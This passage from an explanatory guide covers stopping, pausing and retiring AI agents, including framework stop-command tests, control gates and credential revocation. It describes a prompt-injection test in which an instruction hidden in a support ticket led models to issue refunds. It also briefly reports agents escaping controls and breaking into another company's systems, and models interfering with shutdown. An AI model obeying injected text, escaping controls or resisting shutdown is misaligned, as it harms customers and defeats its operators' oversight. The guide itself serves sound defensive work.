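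Shajari built a prototype on an open-source trading program with a simulated broker. In one test, the market moved into conditions that the agent's evaluation hadn't covered. The evidence was still valid but no longer applied, and the epoch went from 1 to 2. The agent could no longer trade live, only propose orders, and its maximum order fell from $10,000 to $1,000. When the market returned to normal, the agent regained its authority under epoch 3. The ceiling stayed at $30,000 throughout.

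In another test, the system rejected an order approved under epoch 1 after epoch 2 had begun, and the order never reached the broker. Changing a dashboard's colour theme did not affect the agent's authority, as intended.

In the most informative test, two policies received the same evidence after the same change. The cautious one ended live trading and capped orders at $1,000, while the other allowed live trading up to $5,000. Someone therefore still has to decide how much risk to accept.

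These tests show that the mechanism does what Shajari designed it to do, but they don't show that it prevents harm in practice. Shajari wrote both the system and the tests, has patent applications pending on related methods, and didn't compare the system with other good continuous-authorisation systems. The tests also supplied each change directly, so they didn't measure how long the system would take to detect one, and an epoch can't advance in response to a change until it is detected. The queue example is only an illustration, since the test gave the outdated order directly to the checking software. A real broker could also accept an order just as the authority behind it changes.

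Recalculating authority took an average of 3.6 microseconds in a benchmark that used a security configuration instead of the trading one. Most of the work would be collecting good evidence and listing what it depends on.

### When an alarm justifies a stop

The retailer can express its tolerance for risk as a threshold. Suppose stopping the assistant costs c dollars an hour in staff time and delayed replies. Continuing costs h dollars an hour if the assumption has failed, and nothing if it still holds. If the probability of failure is p, continuing costs p × h an hour on average, while stopping costs c either way. Stopping is therefore cheaper when

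p > c/h

For illustration, let c be $300 and h be $6,000. The threshold is then 5%.

The probability that an alarm is real depends on how often the assumption fails and how accurate the monitor is. Suppose the assumption has failed at 1% of checks, and the monitor detects 90% of these failures but raises a false alarm at 5% of the other checks (also illustrative). In 1,000 checks, the monitor would detect nine of the 10 failures and raise about 50 false alarms, so about 15% of its alarms would be real. This is above the 5% threshold, so the retailer should pause the assistant even though the alarm is probably false. Continuing would cost about $920 an hour on average, compared with $300 for pausing.

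Narrowing may be better than either pausing or continuing unchanged. Suppose that having staff approve each refund costs $100 an hour and reduces the harm from a failure to $600 an hour. At a 15% probability of failure, narrowing costs about $190 an hour on average, which is less than pausing. With these figures, narrowing is the cheapest choice when the probability is between about 2% and 33%. This no longer holds if the staff approve refunds without reading them, because the harm then stays near $6,000 an hour.

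The calculation's most serious gap is that it leaves out irreversible harm. It treats a 1% chance of losing $600,000 as equal to a certain loss of $6,000, although the larger loss might bankrupt the retailer. Some harms have no sensible price, such as revealing a customer's new address to a violent former partner. The retailer should block actions like that. For other harms that are hard to undo, it should pause the assistant at a probability below c/h, because it can reverse an unnecessary pause more easily than the harm.

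If the retailer doesn't know h, the hourly cost of a failure, it can work out how high h must be to justify a pause. When the alarm puts the probability of failure at about 15%, pausing is worthwhile if h is more than about $1,950 an hour, so the manager only needs to judge whether a failure would cost more than that. The 1% base rate is also a guess, but in this example the decision to pause holds as long as the true rate is above about 0.3%.

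The cost c also depends on how long the pause lasts. An hour's pause might only delay some replies, while a week's pause could lose customers. The retailer pays for the pause, but customers bear part of the harm if the assistant continues, so a retailer that counts only its own losses will set h too low and stop too late.

### Automatic stops and human decisions

Some stops shouldn't wait for anyone to do this calculation. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) gives four conditions under which software can enforce a rule while an agent is running. The software must observe the event before the action happens, the rule must be definite enough to apply, the interruption must be tolerable, and a later review would come too late. The $200 refund limit meets all four. A rule that the assistant must treat customers fairly doesn't meet the second, because software can't reliably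 decide what is fair in each case.

Spending caps, limits on the number of actions per minute, and lists of forbidden actions are therefore good automatic triggers. Besides enforcing the $200 limit, the retailer's software could pause the assistant if total refunds exceed an illustrative cap of $5,000 in an hour, though this might stop legitimate refunds after a product recall. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, describes this general trade-off, in which stricter rules reduce catastrophic risk but may block harmless unusual cases. People should decide when the evidence is ambiguous or stopping would hurt someone, and retirement should always be their decision.

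The software that stops an agent should run separately from the agent, because a malfunctioning agent may not process a stop command correctly. A guide to AI kill switches by the trade publication TechTarget also recommends this separation, but exaggerates in claiming that an agent able to ignore a stop command will do so. The guide also recommends that an agent switch to a locked or limited mode if it loses its connection to the kill switch. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies a similar rule to individual actions, which don't go ahead if a required control is unavailable.

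Attackers can also abuse automatic stops. Shajari warns of "authority-denial" attacks, in which someone produces evidence that makes an agent look bad so that the system keeps reducing the agent's authority. For example, a stranger could flood the refunds assistant with fake complaints until it reached its spending cap. The retailer should still stop paying at the cap, but it could keep the assistant reading mail while a person reviews the complaints.

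### Who may stop and who may restart

More people should be able to stop the assistant than to restart it. With the figures above, a mistaken pause costs the retailer $300 an hour, while a mistaken restart could cost $6,000. The payments engineer and anyone on duty in customer service should therefore be able to pause the refunds assistant without asking permission. Software should have the same power for cases where a person would be too slow. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) makes this point about automated overseers and adds that there should be a safe way to resume if the interruption proves unwarranted.

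The owner should decide whether to restart the assistant, together with someone who is not under pressure to clear the queue. The retailer needs a deputy for each, since the failed assumption may be that the owner is still there. None of this affects a regulator's legal power, if any, to order a stop.

Before restarting, they should be able to confirm that:

- they know the cause, or have removed the permission that made it harmful
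- recent evidence, and not just the end of an alarm, shows that the assumption holds again
- the assistant has passed the relevant tests in its current configuration
- someone has found the actions it took while the assumption was false, and has corrected them or assigned the work
- the monitor that should have detected the failure now detects it in a test

A pause also needs a deadline. Without one, the assistant can stay paused for months with its access intact and nobody responsible for it. When the deadline passes, the pause should become a halt.

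The assistant should usually return in stages. For example, staff could approve every refund on the first day, then only those above $50, and then none below the $200 limit. Shajari recommends that an agent's authority fall faster than it rises, with a waiting period to prevent it from switching back and forth. Decisions to restore authority should be based on records the agent doesn't control, and success in a simulation may not carry over to live work. The trading tests covered losing and regaining authority, but not regaining it gradually.

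### Two withdrawals of public assistants

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa, which researchers had designed to help prevent eating disorders. The version they tested could give only prewritten answers. In TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, NEDA's chief executive says the arrangement with Cass, the company that ran Tessa, left "zero opportunity for generative programming". This operating assumption had failed in 2022, when Cass added a feature that generated new answers.

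Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) gives both sides' accounts of that change. Cass's founder says NEDA's contract covered it, while NEDA's chief executive says Cass never told the charity and that the charity would not have approved. Either way, the researchers' tests no longer applied to the chatbot that people were using.

In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, who had had an eating disorder for years, tried the chatbot Tessa and received weight-loss advice, including a daily calorie limit. She posted about it and sent screenshots to NEDA, Tessa's deployer. Less than 24 hours later, on May 30, NEDA announced that it had halted Tessa, taking it down "until further notice".

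NEDA acted quickly once the problem was public, but there had been earlier warnings. In October 2022 the head of another eating-disorders charity complained that Tessa was telling her to avoid "unhealthy" foods. The wording was soon gone, but Cass and the original designers still disagree about who wrote it. Cass's founder also says NEDA told the company about an early 2023 incident involving the generative feature, though NEDA's chief executive doesn't know which incident this was. If the founder's account is right, NEDA had seen a generated answer break its guidelines months before it stopped the chatbot. Stopping it also removed a source of support while NEDA was closing its human helpline.

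New York City took much longer to withdraw its MyCity chatbot, which it launched in September 2023 to answer business owners' questions. On March 29, 2024, the news site The Markup and its partner THE CITY reported that the chatbot was giving illegal advice, including that employers could take a share of their workers' tips. Four days later, Mayor Eric Adams said it would stay online while the city fixed it (The Markup, *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*, 2024). The city added a warning not to use the answers as legal or professional advice, but when a reporter asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes.

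Adams argued that the city would find and fix the problems. Public use reveals errors, but the city could have found many of them in a closed trial, without giving business owners wrong answers about the law. The city improved some answers and seems to have limited the questions the chatbot would answer. In March 2025, however, it expanded the chatbot to cover city services in general.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot still gave inconsistent answers. Of the 70 people who rated its answers in July and August 2025, 50 were dissatisfied. These ratings don't give an error rate, because users asked more than 2,200 questions in those months and few rated the answers. The city's technology office claimed more than 95% accuracy, but the auditors calculated between 84.8% and 92.7% for August by counting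 every question asked. Without an agreed measure and threshold, the office and the auditors could argue about these figures indefinitely while the chatbot stayed online.

New York City shut down its chatbot because of a change of mayor and a budget gap. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), a member of new mayor Zohran Mamdani's transition team had seen the reporting on the chatbot and suggested cutting it to save money. In late January 2026, Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at about half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by February 4, more than 22 months after the first report of illegal advice.

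Users would probably have lost little if the city had stopped the chatbot sooner, because the city's ordinary website already had information for businesses. The city could have agreed at launch to pause the chatbot if, for example, more than 5% of a weekly sample of its legal answers were wrong. Under that rule, an official would have had to justify keeping it online in April 2024.

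## Stopping work that is already under way

NEDA and New York City could stop their chatbots by taking them offline, because the chatbots only answered questions. The refunds assistant also moves money, and someone may shut it down while a refund is still being processed.

### From the stop request to the last refund

Suppose the assistant asks the payment company for an $80 refund at 9:59:58, and the manager presses stop at 10:00:00. At 10:00:01 the harness stops waiting for an answer and shows "stopped" on the manager's screen. The payment company moves the money at 10:00:04, so the customer gets the $80 after the manager has seen that the assistant has stopped.

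The delay arises because a stop request passes through several pieces of software. The interface records the request, and the harness reads it, perhaps only between steps. The harness then tries to end the model's current reply and any tool calls. None of this software notifies the payment company, which completes any payments it has already accepted.

The stop can still prevent the refund only if the refund hasn't passed its commit point. *Stop Means Stop* (Sajjad Khan, 2026), a study of how agent software handles stop commands, defines this as the point after which the tool can't revoke the action by itself. An email reaches that point when the tool hands the message over for delivery. Once the refund has passed its commit point, the retailer can only try to offset it.

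People can add far more delay than software. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a procedure that OpenAI adopted after AI agents escaped their controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. A monitor alerts staff to dangerous behaviour, and they must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This default is sensible because staff who can't decide have to pause. But at 20 refunds an hour, the refunds assistant could pay another ten during those 30 minutes.

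### Killing the process or finishing the step

An immediate kill ends the software at whatever point it has reached. A drained stop accepts no new work, lets the current step finish or saves a checkpoint (a record of the run's progress), and then ends the run.

To pay a refund, the assistant asks the payment company to send the money, writes the payment number in the order record, emails the customer and closes the complaint. If an engineer kills the harness just after the payment, the customer has the money but the order record doesn't show it. An employee or a restarted harness may then pay the same refund again. A drained stop would have let the assistant record the payment before shutting down.

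Draining is risky because it lets the assistant finish its current step. If the refund policy changed this morning, finishing one refund under the old rules costs the retailer at most $200, so draining is the better choice. If the assistant is sending customers' addresses to a stranger, finishing the step would cause further harm, so the engineer should kill the process and repair the records later.

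A drained stop also relies on software that may be faulty, so it needs a deadline, such as 30 seconds, after which something outside the harness kills the process. Each step has to be short enough to finish before the deadline. If the assistant treated a whole night's mail as one step, draining could take hours.

The choice hardly matters for much of the assistant's work. Killing it while it is reading mail or composing a reply wastes only some computing time, because it hasn't yet changed anything outside itself. Even during a payment, the retailer may not have to choose if its software can tell new side effects from those already sent. It can then block the new ones at once and give the others a short time to finish.

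MuleSoft, a Salesforce company that sells a kill switch for agents, advises its customers to define a soft stop and a hard stop in writing for each critical agent before they need to use one. For the refunds assistant, the retailer could specify a drained stop for an outdated policy and an immediate kill for a suspected break-in.

### Safe repeats and later corrections

After a kill, someone has to deal with the refund whose outcome nobody knows. Sending the request again is safe only if it is idempotent, which means that repeating it changes nothing further. Closing a complaint is idempotent because a closed complaint stays closed. Paying the $80 refund is idempotent only if every attempt carries the same label, called an idempotency key, and the payment company checks that label before paying.

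Khan describes three ways to make the key. A programmer can name it after the action, such as "refund for order 5512". Software can compute it from the contents of the request. The third way uses the identifier that the agent software gives each tool call, but some software may issue a new identifier when it reruns a step, which makes a repeated refund look new. A key can also be too broad. If it contains only the order number and a customer returns two items from one order, the payment company rejects the second refund as a duplicate. This is less serious than paying twice, because staff can see the rejection and correct the mistake.

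Compensation is a later action that offsets an earlier one. The retailer can ask a customer to return a mistaken refund, or can send a correction after a wrong email, though the customer may already have acted on the first email. When an action has several phases, a stop has to account for each one. For example, a shop may reserve money on a customer's card and collect it later. If work stops between these steps, the reservation stays in place until it expires or someone releases it.

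A compensating action is itself a side effect, so staff or a separate program should carry it out rather than the assistant whose judgment is in doubt.

### Testing what stop commands do

Most deployers don't write a harness from scratch. They use a framework, a software library that runs the model and its tools and usually includes commands for pausing, cancelling and setting time limits. Khan tested whether these commands do what an operator would expect, and expressed that expectation in four clauses:

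- **B1, approval:** none of the run's gated side effects, meaning those that need approval, happens between the pause and the decision.
- **B2, rejection:** a side effect that someone rejects never happens.
- **B3, resumption:** each side effect happens at most once.
- **B4, cancellation and timeout:** once the caller sees that the run has stopped, no further side effect of that run takes place.

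Khan inferred these clauses from the commands' names and documentation. According to the documentation for LangGraph, one of the frameworks, a developer can "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input", which sounds as if the whole run pauses. Khan calls the failures a mismatch between expectation and behaviour, and leaves the frameworks' maintainers to decide which are bugs.

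The basic tests used no language model. Each was a tiny scripted workflow whose tool wrote a line to a log at its commit point, and Khan decided beforehand what would count as a failure. Tests like these show which failures a framework permits, but not how often they happen.

Khan tested six frameworks, and none satisfied the whole contract:

| Framework and version | Another action ran during an approval pause | Action repeated on resumption | Action landed after cancellation | Action landed after a timeout |
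|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows (core 0.14.23) | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework (core 1.10.0) | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | No |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | Has no approval before an action | Not tested | Yes, from a worker thread | The action landed, and only then did the timeout error appear |
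| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All five frameworks that offer approval before an action let another action run while approval is pending. The five represent four separate designs, since LangGraph.js is the JavaScript version of LangGraph. CrewAI requests human feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no approval pause during which another action could run.

### Two refunds and one approval

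Suppose the retailer now requires the manager to approve any refund above $50 that the refunds assistant requests. A customer complains about a $120 kettle and a $30 lamp, and the model requests both refunds in the same turn. The framework starts a separate branch of work for each. The kettle's branch waits for approval, while the lamp's branch needs none and pays the $30.

The manager sees a paused run on the screen, recognises the customer from an earlier fraud, clicks "reject" and assumes the customer got nothing. The rejection stops the kettle refund, but the $30 has already gone to the customer.

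In a sense the framework followed its instructions, since the retailer had not required approval for a $30 refund. But the manager judged the whole complaint and could not have known that half of it was already settled. An approval screen should therefore show what else the run has done or is doing.

A faster reply from the manager couldn't have prevented the second action. Khan tested five pause lengths in LangGraph, from zero to two seconds, with 20 trials each, and the second action ran during the pause every time. LangGraph works in rounds, starting a group of branches together and moving on when they finish. The second action is in the same round as the pause, so it runs before anyone can answer.

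To check that the result didn't come from a few contrived workflows, Khan generated 1,000 random ones in LangGraph, each with three to eight steps, one approval and one to three actions. All 577 actions in the same round as the approval ran during the pause. None of the 331 independent actions in later rounds did, nor did any of the 363 actions that followed the approval on its own branch.

Because of this regularity, engineers using LangGraph can prevent the leak by arranging the workflow so that no action runs in the same round as an approval. The sweep covered only LangGraph, so users of other frameworks would have to test the remedy themselves.

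### Resuming, cancelling and timing out

Resuming after an approval pause can also repeat work that was already done. Both versions of LangGraph rerun the interrupted step from its beginning, so a step that emails a customer or pays a refund before asking for approval of something else will send the email or pay the refund twice. LangGraph's documentation describes this behaviour, and a developer can avoid the repetition by putting the approval first or using an idempotency key. Three of the other frameworks keep a record of completed work and didn't repeat it in Khan's tests.

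Cancellation often fails because of where the tool runs. A framework may hand a slow tool to a worker thread, a separate line of execution inside the same program. Cancelling the run makes the framework stop waiting for the thread, but the thread keeps running. In three Python frameworks, Khan also tested tools written to be interruptible, and cancellation stopped them. In LangGraph.js, even tools written this way kept running, because JavaScript can't interrupt such work from outside. An operator can't tell from a "cancelled" message which kind of tool was running.

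The frameworks differed most on timeouts, which suggests that their developers could avoid some of these failures. The OpenAI framework doesn't allow its timeout to be set on a tool it can't interrupt, so a developer learns of the limitation while building the assistant. The tested versions of LangGraph and the Microsoft framework had no built-in run timeout, so Khan set a time limit in the surrounding program, and the actions took effect after it expired.

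Khan also ran the same tests on Temporal (server 1.31.2, Python kit 1.30.0), a system built for work that must survive crashes. Temporal keeps a journal of completed steps. An action taken before the approval happened exactly once, even after Khan shut down the worker program and made a new one replay the whole history. On the other tests, Temporal behaved much like the agent frameworks. A second action ran while the first awaited a decision, and an action took effect after a timeout. Cancellation stopped a tool that sent Temporal regular reports ("heartbeats"), but an otherwise identical tool without heartbeats completed its action.

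Khan doesn't count these results as broken expectations, because Temporal's documentation describes its cancellation and timeout behaviour and never suggests that waiting on one branch pauses the others. Still, the results mean a retailer that rebuilt its assistant on Temporal would solve the problem of repeated actions but still have to deal with the other problems.

### How often models set off the leak

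The lamp refund went through because the model issued requests for two actions at once. Models that always issued one request at a time would rarely cause this failure, so its practical importance depends on how often models issue several together.

Khan first gave five models ten tasks, each with one consequential tool and two harmless look-up tools, and counted how often a model called the consequential tool together with a look-up. GPT-4o did so in 14% of the runs in which it used the consequential tool, and in 75% on its worst task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%. The other three models almost never did, but they also never combined two harmless look-ups, which suggested that the service they shared for relaying requests might be responsible. Through other services, the rate was 8% for Llama 3.3, 2% for a newer Gemini model, and zero for a newer DeepSeek model.

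Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and had each model run the three tasks most likely to cause trouble 100 times each. An action ran during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek. This happened every time a model made the risky combination of calls.

The figure of 215 is easy to misread. Khan put the approval on one branch of the workflow and the consequential action on another, so the action didn't have to wait for its own approval. If the retailer attached the approval to the refund tool itself, that refund would wait, and only other actions in the same round could leak. The 100% leak rate results from this arrangement and from how LangGraph schedules work, and Khan acknowledges that the scheduling makes the rate unsurprising. The live runs add a measurement of how often these models make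 the calls that the leak requires, on tasks that Khan picked because they provoke it.

This failure is much less of a concern on ordinary tasks. Khan ran GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated retail and airline customer service, and recorded 431 turns in which they used tools. In 71 of these turns, the model requested at least one write (an action that changes something), but none of the 71 also included a harmless look-up. Both models tended to look things up in parallel and then make changes one at a time. Khan calls the everyday gap latent because the frameworks allow the failure but the models' habits usually prevent it.

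GPT-4o requested two or more writes together in nine of its 52 turns with writes, while Claude never did. The tasks offer many opportunities to do this, since the benchmark's own solutions require at least two writes in 45 of 115 retail tasks. When Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs of two independent actions each, such as publishing something and announcing it, the model requested both actions at once in all 500 runs.

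An attacker can also cause this combination. Khan hid an instruction in a support ticket to issue a refund. GPT-4o obeyed and requested look-ups alongside the refund in 95 of 100 runs. Llama 3.3 did the same in 19, Claude in seven and a Gemini model in none. All 121 refunds went out during the approval pause, again with the approval on a separate branch.

There is less evidence from real use. Khan found 13 reports by other developers of failures to stop or resume properly. Six concerned repeated work, two cancellation, and five approvals on parallel branches. None of the five approval reports describes an action that happened while somebody was deciding. Khan suggests that operators might not notice such an action, but it may also be rare.

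Newer models have replaced most of those that Khan tested, and a model's tendency to act in sequence could change with any update. The retailer can easily check its own assistant by searching the logs for turns with two or more writes. If it finds any, it can set the harness to carry out only one write per turn. τ-bench's standard agent does this by keeping only the first tool call. The limit slows the assistant a little and doesn't address repeated actions or late cancellations.

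### A gate outside the framework

Khan argues that software has three options when an approval and another action share a step. It can make the other action wait, which loses the speed of running them in parallel. It can let the other action run while the approval is pending, which is the leak. Or it can submit every action to a separate decision that doesn't depend on the framework's schedule.

SoundGate, a program that Khan wrote, takes the third option. It runs outside the framework, and a tool must ask it for permission before each side effect. The tool identifies the run and the action and indicates whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then applies these rules in order:

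1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If this action has already had permission in this run, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If someone has rejected the action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until someone decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The first rule is that a cancelled run may not make payments, even if one of its worker threads survives the cancellation and keeps computing. A hold stops only the action it applies to, so the assistant can still look up orders while a refund waits.

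These rules don't include a paused run, so if the retailer's software marks the $30 lamp refund as not needing approval, rule 5 releases it while the kettle refund waits, as before. To hold the lamp refund too, the retailer must itself mark it as needing approval, perhaps by requiring approval for every refund in a complaint that includes one above $50.

When the consequential actions were marked for approval, the gate blocked every failure Khan had found in the six frameworks. In the 1,200 live runs, no action got through the gate during a pause. To test whether the gate also lets legitimate work through, Khan ran 20 τ-bench conversations with every write approved immediately. All 20 writes the agent requested went ahead, with a median delay of about one millisecond. Twenty conversations are too few to show that the gate has no effect on success rates.

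Khan designed both the gate and most of the tests, but also checked the gate's logic with machine-verified proofs and compared the running program with the verified model over 12 million operations. Khan found and fixed two errors this way, one of which could have released the same action twice.

All of these results depend on every side effect passing through the gate. Connecting a tool takes about 22 lines of Python, but finding every tool in a real company's software takes much longer, and one forgotten tool can let an action bypass the gate unnoticed. Khan's remedy is to have the operating system block the tools' network access to everything except the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time it tries to act, which is inconvenient but safe. This would cover the refunds assistant's payments and emails, which both travel over the network, although the retailer would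 still need a controlled route for the payments that the gate releases. An assistant that changes shared files would need further restrictions.

The gate also creates some problems of its own:

- **Missing refunds.** SoundGate records its permission before the tool acts. If the harness crashes between the two, the gate rejects a second attempt as a duplicate, and the customer gets nothing. The retailer's comparison with the payment ledger would catch this.
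- **Duplicates across runs.** The gate recognises a repeated action only within one run. If the manager cancels a run and the nightly job starts another that reads the same complaint, the gate could release the same refund again. An idempotency key that identifies the complaint, and that the payment company itself checks, would prevent this.
- **Corrections.** After a cancellation, the gate refuses all further actions from that run, including any that would put a mistake right. Staff have to make corrections separately.
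- **Late arrivals.** The gate can't recall a payment that it has released. If the manager cancels a moment later, the money may still move after the screen shows that the run has stopped.
- **Downtime.** If the gate is unavailable, the assistant can't pay anyone. Khan considers this the right trade for irreversible actions.

### Where to apply the stop

A gate for side effects is one of several places where a deployer can stop an assistant, and each leaves something running.

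| Where the stop acts | What it stops | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | New decisions by the model | Tool calls that the model has already requested, and any part of the harness that works without the model |
| Harness | The loop that feeds mail to the model and starts tool calls | Worker threads, requests already sent, and restarts by recovery software |
| Tool gateway | Every new side effect that passes through it | Actions it has already released, tools that bypass it, and further use of the model |
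| Payment or mail service | New actions at that service | Actions at other services, and payments or messages it has already accepted |

Some products called "kill switches" act mainly on the first of these. The switch in CrowdStrike's security product *Falcon Guardian* cuts off access to chosen models and providers at a gateway, and the company lists the ability to stop a particular type of agent as "coming soon". EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* reports that the switch became available on November 3, 2026, and that CrowdStrike plans to add the ability to terminate agents on users' machines but has given no date. Cutting off the model is quick and requires no knowledge of how the assistant works. But if the model has just requested ten refunds, the harness may issue all ten without calling the model again.

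MuleSoft describes finer control, which lets an operator stop a single request, a session, one copy of an agent or a whole customer account. A hard stop prevents the agent from reaching models through any of MuleSoft's proxies and from communicating with other agents on the network. These controls should let the retailer stop the refunds assistant without disturbing its other assistants. MuleSoft's description covers traffic to models and between agents, so a hard stop may not block payment requests that a retailer's harness sends directly to the payment company.

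MuleSoft also offers a restore command, which returns the agent to its exact state before the stop. The company presents this as a reason to stop early, since a false alarm then causes a delay of only seconds. That is a good argument when nothing was in progress. But if the $80 refund went through after the stop, the restored assistant may still list it as unpaid and try again. Before restoring the assistant, someone should compare its unfinished actions with the payment company's ledger.

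Having the payment company refuse the assistant's key is a good final safeguard but a clumsy first step, because the assistant may keep promising refunds it can no longer issue.

For an ordinary fault, the retailer should therefore cancel the run at the tool gateway first, which blocks new payments and emails together. It can then give requests already released, say, half a minute to finish, kill the harness, and record that the stop was deliberate. It should cut off the model last, which mainly saves money. In a suspected break-in, the retailer would do all of this at once and also ask the payment company to refuse the key.

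In some experiments models have interfered with being shut down, which is another reason to enforce the stop outside the model.

MuleSoft recommends testing how to kill and restore an agent on one that isn't in live use. For the refunds assistant, the most revealing test would use a test payment account that takes ten seconds to respond. An engineer would start a refund, press stop after three seconds and watch the account for a minute. The engineer would then restart the assistant with the same complaint still in its queue and count the refunds.

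## Withdrawing credentials and delegated authority

When the payment company refuses the refunds assistant's key, the assistant still has its mail token. It may also have passed some of its authority to a sub-agent or read passwords for other systems. The retailer has to find all of these, and a different company may have to act on each one.

### Access tokens and refresh tokens

The mail token works through OAuth, a standard that lets a program act in an account without knowing the password. The manager approves the access once, and a server then gives the assistant two tokens. The assistant sends the access token with every request to the mail service, and this token often expires within an hour. The refresh token lasts much longer, and the assistant uses it only to get a new access token when the old one expires.

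The retailer needs to revoke both the access token and the refresh token. If it revokes only the access token, the harness can use the refresh token to get another, usually within seconds. If it revokes only the refresh token, the current access token keeps working until it expires.

The payment key is a static API key, a secret string that works for anyone who has it until someone disables it. Surapani and colleagues compare six kinds of credential and report that static keys are revoked manually and irregularly. The arrangement they consider strongest combines a permanent identity record with narrow permissions that expire quickly. Most of an agent's access then ends even if nobody remembers to remove it.

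### Seven steps

For a planned retirement, the retailer could work through these steps in order:

1. Stop issuing tokens to the assistant. Otherwise the harness may replace each token as fast as an administrator revokes it.
2. Revoke its refresh and access tokens, and end any sessions in which a service has already signed it in.
3. Disable its static keys and service accounts, which are logins that belong to software instead of a person. One account may have several keys, so it is safer to disable the whole account than the one key everyone remembers.
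4. Notify connected systems, which may keep their own sessions or copies of the assistant's permissions.
5. Remove the assistant's identity from the central directory and from other services' access lists.
6. Rotate (replace) every shared secret that the assistant could read.
7. Record which identifiers and keys are permanently invalid, so that nobody recreates the identity.

After a theft, the retailer should disable the stolen credential immediately and then return to the top of the list.

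Rotating the secrets an assistant has seen is easy to forget because they don't belong to the assistant. For example, a colleague may have emailed the warehouse database's password to the customer-service inbox. Revoking the mail token stops the assistant from reading that email again, but the password still opens the database for anyone who has a copy. Other programs may use the same password, and changing it will break them unless someone finds and updates them.

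The final record matters because many companies create accounts automatically. If a setup script still lists the refunds assistant and finds its account missing, the script may create a new one with the same permissions. The retailer needs to remove the assistant from the script and mark the assistant's identifier as retired.

### Telling other systems

South describes several standards that can be used to notify other services of a removal. The System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM) lets a company create, change or delete accounts on other services from its central directory. Companies already use it when employees join or leave. A draft extension adds a record type for agents, so the directory could send deletion requests for the refunds assistant as it would for a former employee. South called this work experimental in October 2025, so the retailer should check which of its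 services support it.

SCIM manages the account itself, while the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is for reporting security events. If the retailer's directory disables the assistant after a break-in, it can notify every subscribed service in close to real time. The retailer's help-desk software, which might have signed the assistant in that morning and would not otherwise check on it until the next day, can then end the session. A related protocol, OpenID Provider Commands, sends a direct instruction instead of a report, such as "Unauthorize", to end a particular account's session.

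These messages reach only the services that someone has connected. The payment company issued its key directly to the retailer, so the company may have no link to the retailer's directory, in which case it wouldn't receive them. The retailer therefore needs a list of credentials that its directory doesn't control, with the name of someone who can disable each one.

### Why revoked access can keep working

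Many services check an access token by verifying its signature and expiry time, without contacting the server that issued it. This is fast, and it works even when that server is down. But these services can't tell when a token has been revoked, so they keep accepting it until it expires.

Okta, an identity software company, sells a product for managing AI agents that includes a "kill switch" for emergencies. To use it, an administrator manually disables the agent's record, the linked application and the associated authorisation server. The agent then can't get new tokens, but its existing ones stay valid, and it may keep working with them, until they expire or the administrator explicitly revokes them.

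How many more actions an agent can take depends on how fast it works and how long its token remains valid. At 20 calls a minute, for example, an agent could make 1,200 more calls with a token that has 60 minutes left, but only 100 with one that has five minutes left. In normal work, most of those calls would be harmless look-ups, but someone who stole the token could use all of them to copy customers' mail.

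Delays in delivering the revocation add to this. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, a proposed method for revoking authority among agents, suggest budgeting for

v × (TTL + δ)

operations, where v is the agent's rate, TTL is the token's full lifetime and δ is the time the revocation takes to arrive. The full lifetime counts because the agent might renew its token just before the revocation reaches the issuer. With a two-minute delay, the refunds assistant could make up to 140 more calls on five-minute tokens and 1,240 on hour-long ones.

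Short-lived tokens have drawbacks, however. An assistant on hour-long tokens renews them 24 times a day, and one on five-minute tokens does so 288 times. The assistant also depends more on the server that issues them. If the server fails for ten minutes at a random time, an assistant on hour-long tokens has about a one-in-six chance of needing a renewal during the failure, while one on five-minute tokens is certain to need one. South adds that long tasks may outlast their first token, so the assistant needs a secure way to renew it. That usually means keeping a refresh token, which is a long-lived secret valuable to attackers. A token might also expire after the assistant pays a refund but before it emails the customer.

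The retailer could use different token lifetimes for different tasks, such as five minutes for sending mail and longer for looking up orders. For payments, a service can check with the issuer each time that the token is still valid. This removes most of the gap, but it slows each payment and blocks all payments when the issuer is down.

South also proposes limiting how many times an agent can use a credential, since a fast agent can do a lot of damage in a short time. If the payment company could issue a key that worked for only 25 refunds, a thief could take at most $5,000 under the $200 limit, however quickly they acted. But the agent might use up the key on a busy afternoon, and someone would have to decide whether to issue another.

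### Assistants that borrow a person's identity

The retailer could have let the assistant use the manager's login instead of giving it a separate identity. South reports that agents often impersonate users this way. Sharing a login is convenient at first, but the payment company's log then shows the manager paying every refund, and the retailer can't block the assistant without also blocking the manager.

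The arrangement is worst when the manager leaves. If the IT department closes the manager's account on the last day, refunds stop without warning. If it leaves the account open to keep refunds moving, a former employee may still be able to log in and issue refunds.

South recommends "on-behalf-of" access instead. The token identifies both the person who delegated the authority and the agent using it, so the retailer can revoke the assistant's access while the manager keeps working. The log also shows which of them acted. This works only if the receiving service reads both identities. The assistant's authority still comes from the manager, so it should end when the manager leaves and resume only if the new owner grants it again.

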